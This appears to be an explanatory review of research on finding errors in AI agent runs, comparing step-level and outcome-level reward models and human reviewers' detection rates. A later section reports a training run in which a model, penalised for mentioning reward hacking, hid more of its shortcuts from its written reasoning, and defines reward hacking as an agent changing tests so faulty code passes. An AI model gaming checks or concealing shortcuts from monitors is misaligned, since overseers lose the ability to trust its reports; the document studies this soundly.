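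An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the coordinating agent saw that the team was stuck in a loop and chose a different next action, but kept the belief that had caused the loop.

Claude also judged whether restoring the agents' own state to the moment before the error would have been enough to prevent it. It judged that this would have worked in 35 runs. In 56 others, it found the fault in the plan, the brief or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agents would have gone wrong again. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun any systems to test this. If the judgement is right, a reviewer who finds an early error in the market report usually has to change the plan or the instructions before sending the agent back.

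### Does an early error call for an early review?

The position of the decisive error depends on the kind of work, so knowing that the typical error enters 18% of the way through isn't enough to decide where to put the reviewer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports where human annotators placed the decisive step in several collections. In the collection that supplied most of the 95 runs, the average was 37% or 46% of the way through, depending on how its makers had produced the runs. In airline and retail tasks, it was between 84% and 100%.

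*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 486 failed runs of customer service and long coding tasks and likewise found that the critical error often came in the middle or later. The agents spent the first part of these runs gathering information and made their important decisions afterwards. In the TRAVERSE benchmark, failed software runs averaged 28 steps, with the first mistake at about step 18. Failed computer-use runs averaged 35 steps, with the first mistake at about step 12. In both domains, the position varied so much that a reviewer who always checked the same step would rarely find the mistake.

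The first error in a run is often not the critical one. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the critical one in each run.

Shen and colleagues restarted an agent from many points in its runs to measure its chance of success at each one. The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, but in 30 of the 47 failed runs, no single step accounted for even half of the total loss. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from these measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting it at the step that a model had marked as the first mistake, using the TRAVERSE rubric, did not raise expected success. A human annotator also marked steps using this rubric, but the chance of success had not dropped at five of the ten that the researchers tested.

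*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a cause inferred from a finished run is only a correlation until someone changes the suspected step and runs the agent again. By that standard, the origins identified in the 95 runs and the first mistakes identified in TRAVERSE are informed hypotheses.

Correcting the decisive error early may work very well. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) took 30 failed coding runs in which annotators had agreed on the earliest decisive error. The annotators replaced that step with a corrected one and let the agent continue, and it succeeded all 30 times. This result probably differs from Shen and colleagues' because the annotators supplied a correct step, while a plain restart lets the agent make the same choice again. *TrajAudit* reports no comparison in which the agent continued from the same point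 without a correction, so some of the 30 runs might have succeeded anyway.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 failures from a simulated back office where agents issue refunds and adjust stock. When the agent repeated its own action and continued, it succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. A single replacement action chosen by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. When a strong model had to make its correction at the last step, the gain was 17.1 points smaller than when it could choose the step.

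All these corrections relied on knowing that the run had failed. A reviewer who stops a run at 18% does not know that, and may not have the evidence to find out. Only 32 of the 95 runs in the study had contradicting evidence in the record when the error was made. In 36 more the evidence arrived later, and in the other 27 it did not appear before the failure. A reviewer who had only the record could therefore have refuted about a third of the errors when they were made. An expert on the Dutch bicycle trade could do better by using evidence from outside the run.

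Early errors are hard to locate even after a run has ended. Wang, Xie and Huo's diagnostic system located 19–26% of errors made in the first fifth of a run, depending on the model it used, compared with 54–57% of errors made in the middle. When it picked the wrong step, it picked one that was too late in 81% of cases, by 14.5 steps on average. An error in the middle leaves good work before it to compare with the bad work after it, whereas the steps after an error in the opening plan are all consistent with that plan.

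Waiting for clearer evidence also risks missing the chance to save a run. Zhao and colleagues found a median gap of one step between the decisive error and the point of no return, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. They also had a model read the beginnings of 600 runs and predict whether each was already past saving. It flagged fewer than 9% of the failures before the point of no return.

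When the model had the task's core requirements as well as its name, it recognised 28.8% of the runs that could no longer succeed, up from 18.2% with the name alone. For runs in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. A person checking the market report early would also need the brief. A plan to study electric cargo bikes in Belgium would look sensible to a reviewer who didn't know that the bicycle maker had asked about the Netherlands.

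## Is it better to check every step or only the final answer?

A reviewer has to read the steps to find where an error entered the market report, but might be able to tell whether the recommendation is right by checking it alone. Since 2022, researchers have compared these two kinds of checking mainly by training reward models, some with process supervision (feedback on each step) and some with outcome supervision (feedback on the final answer). Process supervision worked clearly better on hard mathematics problems, where people had labelled a large number of steps. That advantage disappeared in a comparison across 14 subjects, where a language model had labelled the steps and long solutions were harder to score.

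### How the two kinds of reward model learn

An outcome reward model learns from complete solutions, each labelled by whether its final answer is right, while a process reward model learns from a label on each step. Both kinds take the steps as well as the answer as input, and their names refer only to how the training data is labelled.

Suppose a shop has 40 cargo bikes. It sells 25% of them in May and a third of the rest in June. How many are left? The shop sells 10 bikes in May and 10 of the remaining 30 in June, so 20 are left. A language model might instead write the three steps below.

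| Step | Label in outcome training | Label in process training |
|---|---|---|
| In May the shop sells 25% of 40 bikes, which is 10. | Right | Right |
| June's sales are the same as May's, so it sells another 10. | Right | Wrong |
| 40 − 10 − 10 = 20, so 20 bikes are left. | Right | Wrong, because it rests on the second step |

The answer is right, but nothing in the problem makes June's sales equal to May's. If the shop had sold half of the rest in June, the same reasoning would have given 20, but the right answer would have been 15. An outcome reward model is trained to score this solution as correct, while a process reward model is trained to mark the second step as wrong.

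To choose between complete solutions, developers have to combine each solution's step scores into a single number. If a solution's three steps score 0.98, 0.30 and 0.90, their product is 0.26, their minimum is 0.30 and their average is 0.73. The product estimates the probability that every step is right, but it also penalises length. A sound solution of 100 steps that each score 0.97 has a product of only 0.05, lower than the faulty three-step solution's 0.26, although its minimum is 0.97. The average can hide a bad step among many good ones. The choice may not matter much in practice, since Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found only marginal differences between the methods, with the minimum slightly ahead.

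Researchers usually test a reward model with best-of-N selection. The model picks one of N solutions to each problem, and the researchers check that solution's final answer. They usually compare the results with those of a majority vote, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model.

### Early results in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first broad comparison, on school-level word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They measured two kinds of error separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems where people found at least one wrong step in the solution.

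The researchers also varied how they trained the language model to write solutions. Some versions had five worked examples in the prompt but were otherwise trained only on whether their final answers were right. Others were first trained to imitate human-written solutions, which the researchers count as a form of process supervision. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a vote or a reward model selected one.

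| How the model learned to write solutions | How the choice was made | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
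| Human solutions, then an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Learning from human solutions barely changed how often the final answer was right, but it greatly improved the reasoning. Of every 100 solutions in the third row, about 17 had a wrong answer, 10 had a right answer with faulty reasoning, and 73 were sound throughout. A reviewer who found every faulty step would send back 27 solutions, but repairing 10 of them would not improve final-answer accuracy because their answers were already right. Those repairs would still matter to a pupil learning from the solution, or to a bicycle maker who wants to reuse the method next year.

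The kind of reward model made much less difference. With the same language model, the process reward model lowered final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1% and reasoning error from 4.4% to 3.5%, but the human ratings were too noisy to show whether such a small difference was real. The lowest reasoning error, 3.4%, is the midpoint between two rates. It would be 6.8% if one rater finding a fault were enough, and 0% if both had to, since the two raters never agreed that a solution was faulty.

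The near tie arose partly because the outcome reward models had learned to judge steps. Their scores agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train them. In school arithmetic, wrong methods rarely lead to the right number, so a model that learns to predict right answers may also learn to recognise right steps. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to these problems.

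In the same study, using a reward model after every step to pick the best continuation raised final-answer error by 1–2% compared with choosing among complete solutions. Checking every step is therefore not necessarily better, even when a model can do it with little compute.

To label the steps, annotators used a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers then discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or a problem was ambiguous, leaving 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

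OpenAI's researchers repeated the comparison a year later with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first wrong step in a solution. A process reward model built on GPT-4 and trained on these labels picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both the outcome reward model and the majority vote for every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew as the number of candidates increased. A larger set of candidates probably contains more wrong solutions that look right, which gives a weak reward model more chances to pick one.

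The result also held on 234 questions from recent examinations, which the model could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions to choose from for each question, the process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the vote 61.3%. The outcome reward model did worse than the vote in calculus, chemistry and physics, and its overall lead over the vote came entirely from competition mathematics.

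These figures do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions and the outcome model's training set was about ten times as large. Human labels cost too much for a fully controlled test, so Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, keeping the solutions the same and changing only the labels.

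"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared process supervision, which labels individual steps, with two kinds of outcome supervision, which label only the solution as a whole. The first outcome label recorded whether the final answer matched the answer key. The second recorded whether a large reward model accepted the whole solution, and it worked noticeably better because it did not reward right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Process supervision beat both at every amount of training data tested. Its advantage over the second is more informative, because the same reward model produced both sets of labels, and they differed only in whether they showed where the mistake was.

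Choosing which solutions to label also helped. A random wrong solution often contains an obvious error, which a reward model can already detect. Lightman and colleagues therefore looked for convincing wrong solutions, which a reward model rates highly but whose final answer is wrong. In the simulated experiment, training a reward model equally well took about 2.6 times as many labels when solutions were chosen at random as when most were convincing wrong ones. This selection relied on an answer key, which the bicycle maker doesn't have. The maker's nearest equivalent to a convincing wrong solution is a report that reads well but conflicts with an independent estimate of the market.

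### Can outcome feedback replace step labels?

Labelling 800,000 steps is expensive, so it matters whether outcome labels could provide the same information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied this mathematically. In their model, a run has H steps, and each step earns a reward that depends on the situation s and the action a. Process supervision reveals every reward. Outcome supervision reveals only the total:

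R = r(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) + r(s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>) + … + r(s<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>H</sub>)

Similarly, a shopper who kept only the totals from hundreds of supermarket receipts could estimate the price of milk by comparing baskets with and without it, as long as the baskets contain the goods the shopper cares about. The corresponding assumption here is coverage, which means that every combination of situation and action that a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would use must appear often enough in the recorded runs. C is the largest factor by which the new policy uses any combination more often than the recorded runs do.

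For example, a task might have 20 steps, with two possible actions at each. The actions in the recorded runs are random, the new policy always takes the first action, and the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices. Each of the new policy's actions appears in half the recorded runs, so C is 2, but only about one run in a million (1 in 2<sup>20</sup>) matches the new policy from beginning to end. Jia and colleagues proved that coverage of the individual steps is enough to learn from totals. Earlier analyses had suggested that coverage of whole runs was necessary, which would make learning from totals impractical for long tasks.

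Their theorem also assumes that the learner is choosing from a set of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one. With n recorded runs, the error in the estimated average reward of the new policy is then at most a constant times

H<sup>3/2</sup> × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ. The error shrinks as the number of runs grows, and nothing in the formula grows exponentially with the number of steps. In that sense, outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is H. These factors can still be large. If tasks become ten times as long and C and N stay the same, a developer needs 1,000 times as many runs to keep the same guarantee, although the actual need may be smaller.

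For language models, the coverage assumption often holds only when C is too large to be useful. The situation usually includes all the text so far, so two runs that differ in their first sentence never reach the same situation again. In the 20-step example, C would rise from 2 to about a million. The authors acknowledge this problem for a common training method that treats every token as a step. They expect their result to be more useful in settings such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same position.

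Step review can still help a person even where the theorem's assumptions hold. The theorem concerns learning from many runs whose outcomes are known, but the reviewer has only one market report, and the bicycle maker will learn the outcome only after entering the market. The theorem also guarantees only an accurate total, so the scores for individual steps can be wrong. If a learned reward function rates one step 0.2 too high and another 0.2 too low, the total is still right, but someone using the step scores to repair the report would look in the wrong place.

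Developers can judge a step from outcomes more directly if they can restart runs before and after it and compare the success rates. The change in the chance of success is called the step's advantage. When an action has only one possible result, the advantage is V(h<sub>t</sub>) − V(h<sub>t−1</sub>), which is Shen and colleagues' measure of harm with the sign reversed.

It matters that developers reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success, rather than for how high that chance is after the step. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of writing a correct market report. If it starts with the raw trade statistics, the chance falls to 60% because it often misreads them. A careful second step then raises the chance to 100%. If it starts with a magazine's summary instead, the chance rises to 90%, and the second step doesn't change it.

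| | Statistics first | Summary first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after the first step | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of success after the second step | 100% | 90% |
| Total reward if each step earns the level | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Total reward if each step earns the change | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Rewarding the level, meaning the chance of success after each step, favours the summary, the worse choice. Rewarding changes in that chance favours the statistics, because the changes always add up to the final chance minus the starting chance. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding these changes, called advantages, preserves the best policy in general, while rewarding the level can lead to a worse one.

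A correct step can also lower the chance of success. Opening the trade statistics, for example, is the right way to begin, but it lowers the chance for an agent that reads tables badly. A reviewer who judged that step on its merits would approve it and then check the figures carefully.

### Longer solutions and noisier labels

Process supervision also did well in an early test on tasks with tools. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) contains 485 tasks in which a model must combine tools such as web search, a calculator and stock-market data. Annotators judged the model's plan and each later step. When they found a mistake, they rewrote the step, and the model continued from the corrected version. The benchmark includes 1,731 step labels.

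To train reward models, the researchers generated a separate set of examples in which a language model replaced the annotators. The process reward models ranked a correct run first more often than the outcome reward models did, by 19% for runs from a base model and 11% for runs from a fine-tuned one. Judging single steps was still difficult for the models of the time. When asked to choose between a faulty step and the human correction, the best of 16 models, OpenAI's o1-preview, chose the correction 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

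Lee and colleagues reached a different conclusion in October 2025. They compared four kinds of verifier. Each learned from either final-answer labels or step labels, and either gave a score directly or wrote out a check before its verdict. They first trained all four on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then on ten-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health, for which a language model had labelled the steps.

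| Verifier | Choosing answers in mathematics | Choosing answers in 14 subjects | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score, final-answer labels | Last | About level with the step-label version | 0.0005 |
| Direct score, step labels | Third | About level with the final-answer version | 0.0005 |
| Written check, final-answer labels | First, narrowly | First | 0.0571 |
| Written check, step labels | Second | Last | 0.0306 |

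In mathematics, step labels helped verifiers that score solutions directly, consistent with the earlier finding. In the broader test, that advantage disappeared, and among verifiers that wrote out a check, those trained on step labels did much worse. The researchers attribute this to long solutions and noisy labels.

A step-by-step verifier has more chances to be wrong when a solution is longer. Suppose it mistakenly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of each other, and rejects a solution as soon as it flags one step. It would reject 18% of sound solutions with 10 steps and 87% of those with 100 steps. Lee and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions about how errors vary and correlate, the expected squared error of a process reward model's score, on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of an outcome reward model stays below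 a fixed limit.

The experiments support this only in part. Both kinds of process verifier became worse at recognising right answers as solutions got longer. But when subjects were compared, longer average solutions were strongly associated with smaller gains over a majority vote only for the process verifier that wrote out its checks (a correlation of −0.61). There was almost no correlation for the one that scored directly (−0.06).

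Process verifiers also handle recovered errors badly. They are usually trained to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong. In the mathematics test, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer, and process verifiers did particularly poorly on these. Larger process verifiers did even worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned this rule more thoroughly. Agents that repair software recover from most of their first mistakes, so a verifier trained this way would reject many successful runs. Verifiers for long agent runs need a way to recognise when an agent has corrected a mistake.

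To study noisy labels, Lee and colleagues reversed some of the human step labels in mathematics. This strongly affected the process verifier that gave direct scores, while the verifier that wrote out checks was more robust. However, a written check was kept for training the second verifier only if every verdict, up to the first mistake, matched the labels. If the model writing the checks agrees with 95% of labels, 77% of its checks on five-step solutions are kept, but only 21% of those on 30-step solutions. The verifier was therefore trained on too few long solutions. Gains were also smaller in subjects where this imbalance was greater. Using better labels and a looser filter restored few of the missing long solutions and did not improve the verifier, so the experiment could not confirm that their absence caused the poor results.

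The tool experiment may have avoided some of these difficulties because its annotators corrected each wrong step before the model went on. Later steps then started from sound work, and every step could be judged by the same standard. The two studies also used different tasks and training data, so comparing them doesn't show how much the corrections mattered.

The outcome verifiers in the 14-subject comparison used the reasoning to judge the answer, so the comparison doesn't show that a reviewer need only read the answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the final step unchanged, these verifiers became much less accurate. The most successful verifier read the whole solution, wrote out its own check and gave one verdict at the end, but it took more than 100 times as long as a verifier that gave a direct score.

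### When training changes what the reviewer can read

All these experiments assume that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Developers can weaken that connection if they reward or penalise what a model writes while it reasons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, as when an agent changes a test so that its faulty program passes.

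Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often words related to hacking appeared in the model's reasoning, fell by 61% during training. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the shortcuts themselves also became 26% more common, as the signs suggest, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

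This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. The best evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts is a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the written reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. Dragan and Popa gave the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

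The loss lowers D, the chance that a reviewer detects an existing error. A reviewer who looked for shortcuts only in the written reasoning could have found at most 89% of them at the start of training and 64% at the end. The files the agent changed would still show what it had done. Similarly, in the market report, the source table is stronger evidence than the agent's statement that it compared a figure with the source.

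Process supervision does not have to cause this. Uesato and colleagues' models reasoned better after learning from human solutions, and the steps they wrote were the work that people wanted. Google's penalty discouraged mentions of shortcuts in text that described work done elsewhere. In both cases, training acted on the text a reviewer would later read. A model can improve that text by doing better work or just by describing the same work differently.

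Written reasoning may become less informative even if developers avoid such penalties. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do reason in writing. Better base models were more capable without written reasoning, and both reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over it. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Cheng reported in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any newer model. Nobody had noticed it when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that readable reasoning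 might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

### What this means for a human reviewer

Outcome labels take little effort to produce in mathematics because a program can compare each answer with a key. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is right amounts to looking for its first mistake. The market report has no key, so a person who wants to check only its recommendation has to estimate the Dutch market independently or go back to the steps that support the recommendation. Outcome review therefore doesn't save the effort that it saved in the experiments.

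The answer-selection experiments also did not measure the main practical benefit of finding a wrong step, which is that someone can then fix it. They may therefore understate the value of step review when the goal is to correct errors.

The experiments give reasons not to treat every step alike, since false alarms add up over a long run and the agent may already have corrected a wrong step. Before sending work back, the reviewer should check whether the conclusion still depends on the mistake.

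A score for the whole solution can also help decide which solutions a person should check step by step. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline to answer 30% of the problems, its final-answer error on the rest fell from 12.7% to 2.7%. Out of 100 problems, about two of the 70 it answered would be wrong, and about 11 of the original 13 wrong answers would be among the 30 it declined. A person who checked those 30 step by step could correct about 85% of the wrong answers. School arithmetic is an easy setting for such scores, though. If a reward model missed a flaw in a report's plan, it would give the report a high score, and the reviewer would not see it.

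## How well do people find errors at different stages?

The estimate that a person could correct about 85% of wrong answers in school arithmetic assumes that the reviewer finds every faulty step. In experiments, people miss many errors even in short explanations, and how many they miss depends heavily on the kind of error.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 online crowd workers one AI explanation each. Each explanation gave a model's reasons for judging somebody's behaviour acceptable or unacceptable, based on a picture and a written description of a social situation. The researchers left some explanations sound and planted one kind of error in each of the others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated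 how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Explanation | Participants who flagged an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

If 200 of 1,000 explanations contained an omission and the other 800 were sound, reviewers like these would flag 79 of the flawed ones and 124 of the sound ones, so most of their flags would be false alarms. The real detection rates may be even lower than those in the table, because participants did not have to say what the error was. Omissions were the most common error in explanations that six models wrote without any planted faults.

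Participants who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as those who had read a sound explanation. A reviewer's confidence in the bicycle maker's market report is therefore a poor guide to whether the reviewer has found its errors.

### Do explanations help people judge an answer?

An explanation helps a reviewer if it makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong et al., 2026) tested this with 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. Each student judged 16 answers to competition problems, eight with an explanation and eight without. Half the answers in the pool were wrong.

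The students made 127 correct judgements out of 152 (83.6%) from the answer alone and 123 out of 152 (80.9%) with the explanation. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. The students could probably work out many of the answers themselves. The explanations did help language models that had to judge without reasoning first, raising their accuracy from 55% to 85%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps most when it contains information the reader would not otherwise have.

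They also found, using models as the raters, that training can make wrong answers more convincing. Developers often train a model on which of two answers people prefer. Of the wrong arithmetic answers that raters had accepted without an explanation, raters who read a small model's explanations rejected 72% before the model had this training and 60% afterwards. The trained model may also have made subtler mistakes, which would explain part of the drop.

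Outside information made errors easier to catch, but rewording the explanations or adding statements of confidence did not. In mathematics, the researchers had a model compare its explanation with other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions they added fact-check results. The bicycle maker would therefore probably gain more from a second, independent estimate of the Dutch market than from asking the agent to explain its first estimate more clearly.

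The tone of an explanation also affects how often reviewers flag it. Park and colleagues varied the wording of their explanations and found that participants flagged 50.4% of those with words such as "might", 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of those with words such as "definitely". These rates include both sound and flawed explanations, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as some detections.

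People may also accept a wrong answer because the process behind it seems reasonable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one study, six of the 12 participants did so.

### Splitting reasoning into checkable parts

Changing the layout of a solution can make its errors easier to find, at least in short problems. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates four- to seven-step solutions to school arithmetic problems. Some students read plain text. Others saw the same reasoning one step at a time with colour-coded numbers, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram that linked each result to the numbers used to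 calculate it.

Students with plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, and those with the diagram 85.6%. The share who found the exact step containing the error was 66.1% with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram. Students also did better with the other two layouts than with plain text, and none of the three layouts took them longer than plain text.

However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were flawed. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average, so a layout could have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. The 19-point rise in locating errors is the stronger result because students are much less likely to identify the right step by guessing.

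The benefit was much smaller for the longer work of a web agent. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the agent's ordinary record with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the text or screenshot behind it. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

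With the new display, participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But those who missed one were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. One possible reason is that the display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong. Participants also tended to check parts with a clear right answer, such as calculations, and missed errors elsewhere.

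Reading the whole record is often unrealistic. Participants in the first of the three studies found the agent's record long and repetitive. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped or gave up on an agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or attention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on, and interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking instead of reviewing everything. Fatigue is therefore a plausible cause of missed errors, but these findings do not show how fast detection falls as a record gets longer.

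### Errors that leave nothing to notice

Reviewers can find a contradiction by comparing two statements in the text, but to notice an omission they have to know what should be there, because the remaining text may read perfectly well. Some of Park and colleagues' participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating.

Unstated assumptions are similarly hard to see. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants ask the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

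People find more errors when they can compare the work directly with its source. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowd workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place in the table but broke the rules for what to count, even though those rules were on the screen. The study used only ten tables, so differences in their difficulty may explain part of the gap.

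These rates suggest that a person checking the market report with the trade statistics open would usually notice the miscopied sales figure, but might well accept a correctly copied figure that included ordinary electric bicycles as well as cargo bikes.

A list of requirements gives reviewers something to compare the work with. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of an agent's work. Participants correctly judged 65% of the wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's actions. They took about 525 seconds with the list and 390 with the flowchart. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

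### What reviewers miss in finished code

Software is a good test of how well people review finished work because researchers can establish whether a program is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled whether the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, or had a defect that the tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

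Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Of the 43 defects they failed to fix, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. The fix rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average would probably differ for other programs.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Part of that difference must be repair time, so five more minutes of reading might not have revealed the other defects. Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three programs performed. Practice may have contributed as well as the feedback.

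Reviewers can also start approving work out of habit after repeated success. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

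Beck and colleagues found no such effect. Their workers performed about equally well whether the first three AI figures they saw were all right or all wrong. Workers may be less likely to fall into a routine when checking a number against a table than when reviewing a program, because they have to look up every number anyway. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the wider problem the irony of automation, in which people find it harder to intervene reliably as the system becomes more capable.

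Experienced reviewers also reject much code that passes its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after the study adjusted for how strict they were with human work.

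Some of these patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others only had poor style. The maintainers accepted just 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, so a rejection can reflect one reviewer's standards rather than a real fault. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to comments.

Extra items on the screen take time to review. In a randomised trial reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who saw AI-written fixes based on their own comments spent 5.5% longer looking at the code because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The delay disappeared when the developers collapsed the fixes so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to.

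### Reviewing parts, and repairing what is wrong

Checking an agent's work during a run can save time, because people who find an error at the end still have to trace it back. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested this with 48 people who had to repair an agent's errors in simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks during the run reduced the time needed by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

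In an earlier study by the same researchers, eight participants worked with an agent. After seeing a wrong result, they usually read from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the later steps. In three of the 40 trials, they saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later. These tasks had clear right and wrong results, so intermediate checks may save less time on tasks that don't, such as a market research plan.

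None of the three people who noticed the estimated aquarium price went on to find the right total. The prospect of extra work can also discourage people from reporting errors. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to supply the correct value whenever they rejected an AI figure. These workers flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but a fuller statistical analysis found no difference.

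If missed errors cost much more than false alarms, the bicycle maker could let one person mark doubtful figures and another correct them.

### Do experts find more?

In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In Beck and colleagues' study, crowd workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect.

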